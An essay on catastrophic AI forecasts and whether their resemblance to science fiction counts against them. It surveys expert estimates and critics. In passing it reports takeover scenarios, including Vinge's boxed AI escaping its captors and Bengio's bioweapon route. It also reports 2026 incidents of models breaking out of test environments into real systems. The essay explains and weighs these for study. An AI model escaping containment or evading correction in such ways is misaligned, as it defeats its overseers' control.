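# Catastrophic AI forecasts: the charge of science fiction and the argument from past discontinuities

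## What the forecasts say and where they came from

A catastrophic AI forecast is a prediction that advanced artificial intelligence will, with some stated or implied probability, kill most people or permanently remove humanity from control. AI researchers, philosophers and company executives have all made such forecasts. They differ widely on the probability and on the date, but most of them reason through the same four claims:

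1. AI will exceed human ability at nearly everything that takes thought.
2. It will pursue goals that people did not intend.
3. People will be unable to correct it or switch it off.
4. The result will be a catastrophe for humanity.

The claim about ability rests partly on recent progress and partly on the prospect that AI will soon do AI research itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

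A machine can have unintended goals without becoming conscious or hating people. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the danger comes from giving an objective to an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores best on that objective. If the optimiser is more intelligent than the people who gave it the objective, they cannot predict what it will do and may not be able to undo it.

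In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that such a system could not be confined for long. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. For every minute the captors think, the prisoner has almost two years, and sooner or later will come up with "helpful advice" that leads to an escape. The system could then cause a catastrophe without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that human bodies consist of useful resources and that people depend on many more. An AI that took those resources for some other purpose could cause human extinction as a side effect.

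Each claim needs the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every claim a 60% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, ends up at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. At 90% for each, the answer is about 66%. Fairly ordinary differences of opinion about single claims therefore produce very large differences in the total. (The chain is also only one route to disaster. People could misuse AI on purpose, or hand over control of their institutions bit by bit without any system rebelling.)

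The charge of science fiction and the argument from past discontinuities bear mainly on the claim about ability, which concerns whether so large a change could happen and how quickly. They also bear somewhat on the claim of catastrophe, since one of the usual precedents is what humans did to other species. Whether engineers can give an AI the goals they intend, and correct it when they fail, is a technical question that the history of evolution and invention can't settle.

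### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Suppose one system takes a year to build, the next takes six months with the first one's help, and the third takes three months with the second's. If the time kept halving forever, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, since a shortage of chips or a slow experiment could break the pattern at any point. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff of six months would be fast, and one of thirty years would be slow.

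Extrapolation means predicting future values by continuing a pattern in past data. If a town has gained 1,000 people a year for decades, extrapolation gives it 10,000 more in ten years. A discontinuity is a change much larger than the earlier trend predicted. If 30,000 people move to that town in a single year, it gains as many people as it would have in thirty years at the old rate.

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, and the base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the set. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver might use other nineteen-year-old drivers as the reference class. If eight in a hundred of them crashed last year, the base rate is 8%. People disagree about which reference class to use for superintelligence. Classing it with past prophecies of doom gives a very different estimate from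 classing it with past arrivals of a more capable species.

### From coal output to superintelligence

People were extrapolating technology towards a breaking point before computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by the power people drew from coal, which he reckoned had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. Starting from the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship and halving it for each earlier decade, he got 234 for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He then extended the curve forward and concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Adams also anticipated the reaction, writing that science in 1850 "would have smiled at such a romance as this".

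Five years later, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of such predictions, Adams extended the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ten more doublings after 1900 would have multiplied coal output about a thousandfold, but it grew only several-fold. Adams gave very little explanation of why the curve should continue, and he more or less admitted to choosing a convenient doubling time for the centuries before 1800.

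The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He observed that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading either to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "It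 is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (both remarks are reproduced by the blog flyingpenguin in *Good 1964*). He still wanted the machine built soon, because he thought human survival depended on it.

In a passage that Vinge later quoted, I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vinge, who taught computer science and wrote science fiction professionally, brought the idea to a wider public. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, gives as its earliest example a piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a "singularity", a point past which nobody could foresee events. He offered the odd evidence that this prospect was making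 science fiction harder to write. Novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly could no longer imagine an interstellar future, and anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

In his 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The essay contains an early version of the argument from past discontinuities. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans can simulate the results in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such simulations faster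 still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He listed physical extinction among the possible results. If he was wrong, he expected improvement in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then extended the curve back in time. According to Fisher and Severini, he plotted the formation of life, the emergence of brains that could think abstractly and the emergence of technology on one accelerating curve, and put the singularity in the mid-2040s. Many critics saw this as a kind of religion. Others took the prospect seriously and argued about how it would happen and how fast. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008.

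Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject into universities and boardrooms. Bostrom based his dates on expert opinion instead of the accelerating curves. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one such survey of experts, from 2012 and 2013, when some people still ignored these issues or considered them science fiction. Respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after machines reached roughly human level. Fisher and Severini distrust the survey because only 31% of the people approached replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run. They add that many respondents may already have absorbed the singularity idea, in which case the survey only made that idea look scientific.

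That complaint about the dates is fair, but it weakens the book's main argument less, because Bostrom expressly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell made this point against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had polled specialists and found that most expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. Etzioni inferred that few saw a threat, but specialists can believe a danger is real even if they think it is distant.

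In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed too. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, presented the forecast as a dated story. The same year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. A month after the book appeared, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey that had approached more than 4,000 AI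 researchers. Karanam answered the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not".

### Current estimates

Individual estimates run from nearly zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Bengio at 20%, Yudkowsky above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Such lists need careful handling, because sources can report different figures for the same person and the figures may not all refer to extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines*, from the same year, puts him at 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he was describing something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human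 civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI researchers' answers from 2023 with those of 241 language models. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts to assume first slow and then rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard before the event began.

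| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Expert panel, supposing slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, supposing rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Same as above | 2100 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Reported March 2026 | Close to the researchers' question | None | 40–60% |
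| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as the researchers' question | None | 10% |

The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%, well above the median. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of its pessimism. Kauk thinks the language models mostly repeat what people have written, including published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

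The expert panel's answers are the most useful here because they isolate the claim about ability. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Granting that much multiplies the median risk by five. It still leaves the median expert 90% confident that no AI catastrophe on that scale will happen this century, so for these experts a good part of the doubt lies further along the chain. (Their question counted deaths only. A permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not register.)

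"Catastrophic" can also refer to harms far less severe than the end of human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By that definition, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a better than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual.

Some researchers closest to the work have recently become more alarmed. During a public dispute in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the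 journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objected that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The figure expresses a degree of belief, and she is right that it is not a measured frequency, since there is no record of what happened to civilisations that built superintelligence. Replacing the number with a phrase like "meaningful risk" would express the same belief more vaguely, and readers would still have to decide how seriously to take it.

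Because no such record exists, people on both sides use indirect evidence. Sceptics point out that novelists and film-makers were telling this story long before any laboratory could make it happen. Defenders answer that the world has already gone through changes as large as those forecast, and that these too would have seemed absurd beforehand. The questions to settle are whether resemblance to fiction counts against a forecast and whether past discontinuities count in its favour.

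## Why resemblance to science fiction is treated as a reason for disbelief

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in total, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, rather than fake. He wrote that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

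Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction in that reply, and admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals people intend.

Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a good witness to what people inside the laboratories believe and defends him against false stories about his career, but doubts that such people know much about how the world works outside their technical field. In October, the science writer Philip Ball published *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in the magazine *Prospect*. He complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and that the industry has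 spent years teaching the public to react with awe.

Both men think AI can do harm. In October Marcus warned on television that AI would lead to deaths and called for more regulation, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and the other harms AI already does. But they reject the forecast of extinction, which they describe with words such as "science fiction" and "fantasy". Critics use those words to make at least five different arguments, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

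### The idea came from fiction

People were telling stories about murderous machines long before anyone could build one, so perhaps the fear comes from the stories. The blog post *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk* attributes a simple form of this argument to the journalist Nathan Robinson, who has called the danger a "hypothetical computer monster". On this argument, the forecast sounds like a familiar kind of story, and such stories are made up, so nobody needs to worry. The post replies that any accurate description of the future would sound like science fiction, as a chatbot would have to people who grew up before home computers.

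*Current AI harms are also sci-fi* argues that critics who prefer to talk about present harms can't dismiss extinction merely because it appeared in fiction first, since some present harms did too. In a 1958 story by Damon Knight, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022 an image made with the program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges did not realise that a machine had made it. Isaac Asimov published a story in 1958 in which a computer predicts crimes and officials arrest a man before anything has happened, and people now worry about predictive policing.

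A commenter on that essay replied that few critics reason so crudely. He said they mean that the forecast depends on several other things found only in fiction, such as advanced nanotechnology or "backdoors" in the human mind, and that anyone who finds this chain of events natural has probably absorbed it from novels. This is a better argument because it explains why people believe the forecast without assuming that the forecast is true, and it would be damaging if only fiction supported the forecast. But I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion starts from the observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work, which a reader can assess without having read any fiction. The rest of the commenter's argument depends on the checkable claim that the real world shows no sign of the danger.

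### No one has seen anything like it

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the fullest case of this kind. Sixty years after Good, he writes, no system has shown sustained self-improvement. Experiments aimed at it produce modest gains for a cycle or two and then level off, and human researchers made every major architectural advance between 2023 and 2025. He adds that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that the long absence of sustained self-improvement should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

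The MMLU figures are weak evidence for this. Scores on a multiple-choice test can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever is happening to the underlying ability. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion also prove less than they seem to, though the last few years are a fairer test than the earlier ones. An absence counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicted something would have appeared by then. Good's explosion begins once a machine designs machines better than people do. No such machine existed in 1985, so believers and sceptics alike expected no explosion by then, and its absence didn't favour either view.

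In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the computer scientist Walid Saba calls the existential threat from AI "bad science fiction" and argues that present systems could not do deliberate harm even in principle. To cause harm on purpose, he argues, an entity needs a plan made up of smaller goals. It must know that it has achieved one goal before it moves to the next, which requires telling what is now true of the world. Saba says a language model can't carry out a plan because it cannot tell truth from falsehood.

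The steps follow from one another, but the premise about truth is too demanding. When a program runs a command and gets back either "access denied" or a list of files, that result is enough for it to choose the next step, whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which takes several such steps.

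After those incidents, critics could no longer say that nothing of the kind had ever happened, though people disagree about how much the incidents add. Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, still thought the pessimists were wrong when Lehmann (2026) interviewed him for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that, in the OpenAI case, engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet, and that attentive operators could have switched it off at any time. Mitchell's account seems right as far as it goes. The model crossed limits that people had meant to set, which bears on the claim about unintended goals, but it did not prevent anyone from correcting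 it, which the forecast also requires.

More observations of this sort may not bring the two sides together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The opponents seldom disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates lie at opposite ends of the range, describe the present state of the technology in much the same way. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each advance, as they have before. Yampolskiy expects that one unrecovered mistake will be enough. (Podcast guests are hardly a fair sample of researchers, but the pattern fits the written debate too.)

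### Nobody can test it

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the forecasts unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis was and what result would prove it false. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers vague theoretical arguments and many parables instead of evidence. One of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable.

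Surviving the forecast period can be only weak evidence against a forecast of extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the ten years pass safely. The first had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. A listener who began with a 50% probability that each was right should now put the probability that the first is right at about 47%. If extinction had happened instead, the listener would not have been alive to revise her view.

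In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio concedes that nobody has quantitative models of future science and politics comparable to climate models. That leaves experts' subjective estimates, which he thinks are worth something but not enough to set policy alone, and qualitative reasoning, such as asking what would happen if people built a superintelligence with dangerous goals and how likely each part of that scenario is. He adds that those who expect no danger also lack a method for showing that they can control such a system.

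Andreessen's demand is fair, but it applies to claims that AI is safe as much as to forecasts of catastrophe. It is easier to meet for the earlier steps in the argument than for extinction itself. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, or whether models evade correction in tests, and Vinge's 1993 essay gave a deadline and described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Forecasters who name no such signs deserve less trust.

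### It serves the industry

Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. But he objects that talk of extinction flatters the companies, by implying that only men of special genius could have made something so dangerous, and draws attention away from what they are doing now. In the *Prospect* essay, he quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who deplored "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He thinks reporters also helped the companies by writing that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", which makes OpenAI's failure to secure its own test sound like the act of a criminal machine.

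Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at very high valuations, and an investor may reason that a technology able to end civilisation can also do routine office work such as answering email. Marcus goes further and claims that each new round of alarm brings in billions more from investors.

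Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no support for the claim that warnings of catastrophe drove investment in AI in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply alongside the warnings, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both, with neither causing the other. And many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction had no obvious financial stake in AI.

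A speaker's interests affect how much we should trust him, but not whether what he describes is true. If an oil company announced that petrol was explosive, nobody would conclude that petrol was safe. It is sensible to discount the companies' testimony, but a reader who does so should also discount reassurances from people who profit from light regulation, a group that Bengio thinks has done much to weaken AI laws. The charge of self-interest is harder to make against Coxon, who gave up his job in order to speak, and against Hubinger, whose statement that his employer has no plan is unlikely to attract prospective shareholders. Bender's complaint still stands, because skill at training language models does not make anyone an expert on how societies respond to threats.

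### Nobody explains how everyone would die

Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that machines want to take over, which he doubts, that they are superintelligent, which he expects eventually, and that nobody manages to unplug them. He says someone still has to explain how this would kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. In his view, the forecasters imagine a war between people and machines while knowing nothing about war, and they underestimate what people would do to defend themselves. He calls the Yudkowsky and Soares book entertaining science fiction and considers its account of the extinction itself weak and meandering.

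The complaint has some support from people who take the danger seriously. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls being in the kitchen of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford late one night and asking a man there how to picture an AI killing them. The man answered "whirling knives". When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he talked about the OpenAI hacking incident. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

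Bengio does offer a mechanism for extinction. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. Armies seldom use such weapons because their own soldiers and citizens could catch the disease, but that risk would not deter an AI. If the AI also controlled robots capable of physical work, it would not need people to keep its computers running. This proposal is specific enough for a critic to examine, but it doesn't show that the last survivors would die or that nobody would notice the preparations.

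Others reply that people who ask for a mechanism misunderstand the problem. A commenter on the post about Robinson imagines two monkeys in 1777 discussing whether humans threaten their forest. One thinks of machetes and guns, but neither thinks of dams, factories, or laws that coordinate people across a continent. A less intelligent party should expect to lose in ways it could not have listed beforehand, just as a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

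The chess comparison shows the limits of this reply. We trust the champion because we have records of thousands of games in which champions beat beginners, and because the rules guarantee that checkmate is possible. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and killing every person on every continent may be much harder than winning a war. The monkey example is a good reason not to feel safe just because one can't imagine the method, but it is a poor reason for being 95% sure. Marcus's argument also weakens some catastrophic forecasts more than others, since an AI could permanently take control away from people without killing everyone. Forecasters who supply no details have no mechanism, but if they supply many, critics call the result a novel, with some justice, since each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

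### Absurdity as a guide

Many people dismiss the forecast before considering any of these arguments, because it sounds silly. When Carlsmith first heard of the risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Scott Alexander points out in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that someone who dismisses evolution because monkeys turning into humans sounds absurd is making a mistake, but that nobody has time to investigate every absurd-sounding idea.

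Yudkowsky had taken up the subject in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and he allows that judging things by how absurd they seem is often a good one, since most objects do not fall upwards. He names three situations in which it misleads:

1. Someone knows the underlying law and can calculate the answer. A physicist who works out that a helium balloon will rise should ignore how odd it looks.
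2. Someone has abstract evidence, such as a body of studies, and disregards it because the conclusion offends common sense.
3. The surface appearance of things changes so much over the period in question that present appearances are no guide. He thinks the future is usually like this over fifty years.

In 1913, prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud. He had sold shares in his company after saying that people would soon transmit the human voice across the Atlantic, and the prosecutors called this claim absurd and deliberately misleading.

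Yudkowsky still saw limits on what can happen. The twentieth century would have looked bizarre to a Victorian, he wrote, but nothing in it broke the conservation of energy. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists stated it in 1850, before they counted mass as energy.) His boldest claim was that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd did worse than they would have by saying "I don't know".

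Commenters immediately disputed this, arguing that his sample was biased because absurd things that came true are easier to remember than those that never happened, which left few traces. One recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which were accurate.

A common way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities she gave to what happened. Suppose she hears ten absurd-sounding claims, gives each of them 1%, and one comes true. She scores 0.99 nine times over, multiplied by 0.01, or about 0.009. Somebody who gave each claim 10% would score about 0.039, more than four times as much, so she was badly overconfident. But she still scored about nine times as much as somebody who said "I don't know" and gave each claim 50%, who would score only 0.001. If she kept giving such claims 1%, she would do worse than that person only if more than about 15% of them came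 true. Yudkowsky gave examples but no count, so he has not shown that the rate is anywhere near that high. He does show that a claim's sounding absurd is a bad reason to refuse to look at an argument for it.

Carlsmith came to much the same view by observing his own reactions. For years he accepted the case for AI risk intellectually but felt nothing, and he took the lack of feeling as a sign that the case might be wrong. Then he noticed that he was surprised, at a gut level, by things he had fully expected. He had spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured a cleverer version of it. He suspects that part of him had reasoned that the future could not resemble anything in science fiction because this was real life, and so had pictured nothing at all.

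He draws a rule from probability theory. A person whose estimate is 1% today should see at most a 50% chance that it will one day reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will reach 10%. If she thought there was a 60% chance of ending up at 2% or higher, her average future estimate would be at least 1.2%, so she should already hold that estimate now.

Within these limits, a risk estimate can still be likely to rise. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by some date and would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, with no risk if it doesn't arrive. Today's estimate is then 8%, with an 80% chance of rising to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero. Still, to be consistent, anyone who dismisses the risk as 0.1% must be very confident that no future machine will frighten them. Carlsmith doubts that many of those who laugh at the subject could honestly claim that confidence.

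### Films as evidence

Yudkowsky also complained in 2007 about people who answered him by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Hardly any of them believed the films, but they treated the plots as something like historical cases, asking, for example, whether building a clever machine hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. A scriptwriter chose what happens in a film, so nobody learns anything about machines by watching it.

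Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody argued that brain implants would not increase intelligence much, citing a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such implants and was not very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

Stories also mislead in particular directions. Nick Bostrom observed that films almost never show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because that would be dull to watch, though it may be likelier than a war that human heroes win. A novelist has to settle on one version of events and can't write that the hero carried a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, whereas a forecaster ought to assign probabilities in much that way. When people argue about whether the future will be like *The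 Matrix*, they are singling out one very detailed possibility from a vast number. Yudkowsky reckoned that doing so takes about as much information as correctly calling a hundred coin tosses in a row.

The same objections apply to people who use films to support the forecast. A campaigner who shows a clip of marching robots makes the idea easier to call to mind, and people tend to overrate the probability of whatever comes to mind easily, but the clip gives them no reason to expect robots to march. The story of Sable, the invented AI in Yudkowsky's own later book, isn't evidence either. It can make an argument easier to follow, but a reader who comes away more convinced than the argument alone would justify has made the mistake Yudkowsky described in 2007.

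### What a fictional precedent is worth

Even if a film is not evidence about machines, a forecast's origin in fiction might be evidence about the forecast, because ideas that begin in novels may come true less often than others. In probability theory, how much this should matter depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

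Suppose that 1% of 10,000 drastic forecasts are true, which makes 100 true forecasts and 9,900 false ones. Suppose also that 80% of the false ones appeared in fiction first. Whether resemblance to fiction is a reason to doubt a forecast then depends on what share of the true ones also appeared in fiction first. The percentages are illustrative.

| Share of true forecasts that appeared first in fiction | True ones from fiction | False ones from fiction | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a forecast from fiction is true |
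|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 7,920 | 0.75 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 10 | 7,920 | 0.125 | 0.13% |

With the first set of numbers, learning that a forecast came from fiction lowers its probability from 1% to about 0.75%, and hardly anyone would act differently. With the second, it falls to about 0.13%, and the critics would have a serious point. But someone who arrived at 1% partly because the forecast sounds like a film has already made this deduction, and making it again would count the same evidence twice.

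### The record of science fiction writers and futurists

The most systematic evidence comes from Arb Research, a small consultancy, which graded hundreds of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. It drew the predictions from 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of all their nonfiction. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

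Individual cases support this. In 1964 Asimov expected that people in 2014 would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But the Big Issue describes a story of his in which no climber would ever reach the summit of Everest, published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, found the scores somewhat reassuring in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He thinks the main forecasts about advanced AI rest on more careful work than these writers' remarks did, and that they would deserve much more attention even if their record were only as good. He also points out that Arb did not use fiction as a source, so it did not grade the three men on what they were famous for.

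The scores are limited evidence about the likelihood ratio because they measure how often a science fiction writer was right when he was seriously trying to predict, not how many of the great changes in history had appeared in novels beforehand.

The programmer Dan Luu also reviewed the records of well-known futurists and was less impressed. The poor predictors tended to apply one big idea to everything, such as environmental doom, near-infinite wealth from economic growth or the supreme importance of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip). They generally did badly whether or not the idea was correct. They also did not seriously study their past mistakes, and they used a few lucky hits to promote their next predictions. The warning applies to advocates of the intelligence explosion, which is also a big idea, and equally to critics whose one idea is that every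 technology turns out to be hype.

To estimate what share of true forecasts began in fiction, one has to start from great changes that occurred and look backwards. Atomic energy is the best-known case. H. G. Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on radium, and in *The World Set Free* (1914) he described aeroplanes dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a newspaper report of the speech and within weeks thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret. He later said he understood what it would mean because he had read Wells. The United States dropped two atomic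 bombs on Japan twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

In this case a novelist was right and the greatest living expert was wrong, but it is only one case, and people repeat it because it is so striking. Wells also wrote a novel in which travellers reach the Moon using cavorite, a substance that blocks gravity, and nobody has found such a substance. Faster-than-light travel has been common in science fiction for about a century, and physicists are no nearer to achieving it or to teleporting people.

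Wells's two ideas had equally good literary credentials, but physics supported only one of them. Soddy and Rutherford had already measured the energy that radioactive atoms give off, so Wells knew it was there and only had to suppose that someone would learn to release it faster. Nothing in physics suggested that a material could block gravity, and relativity forbids a spaceship from outrunning light. This is the first of Yudkowsky's three situations, in which knowledge of the underlying law should override the impression. Superintelligence looks more like atomic energy. No known law makes the human brain the best possible thinker, as Bengio remarks, and computers already outdo people at many particular tasks. These facts leave superintelligence possible but don't establish how soon it might come or what it would do.

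Any figure for the ratio is a guess, because nobody has drawn up a fair list of drastic forecasts and checked which of them had appeared in novels. The low figure, 0.125, looks hard to defend. It requires nine out of ten great changes to have had no forerunner in fiction, but atomic weapons, voyages to the Moon, talking machines and computer-made pictures all had one. Science fiction writers have imagined so much that large shares of both true and false forecasts must appear in their work, and when the two shares are similar, the ratio is close to one. Something like 0.75 seems more reasonable. That is a small deduction, and a critic who wants a larger one would have to base it on Marcus's missing mechanism or some other fault in the forecast itself.

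## Forecasts written as stories

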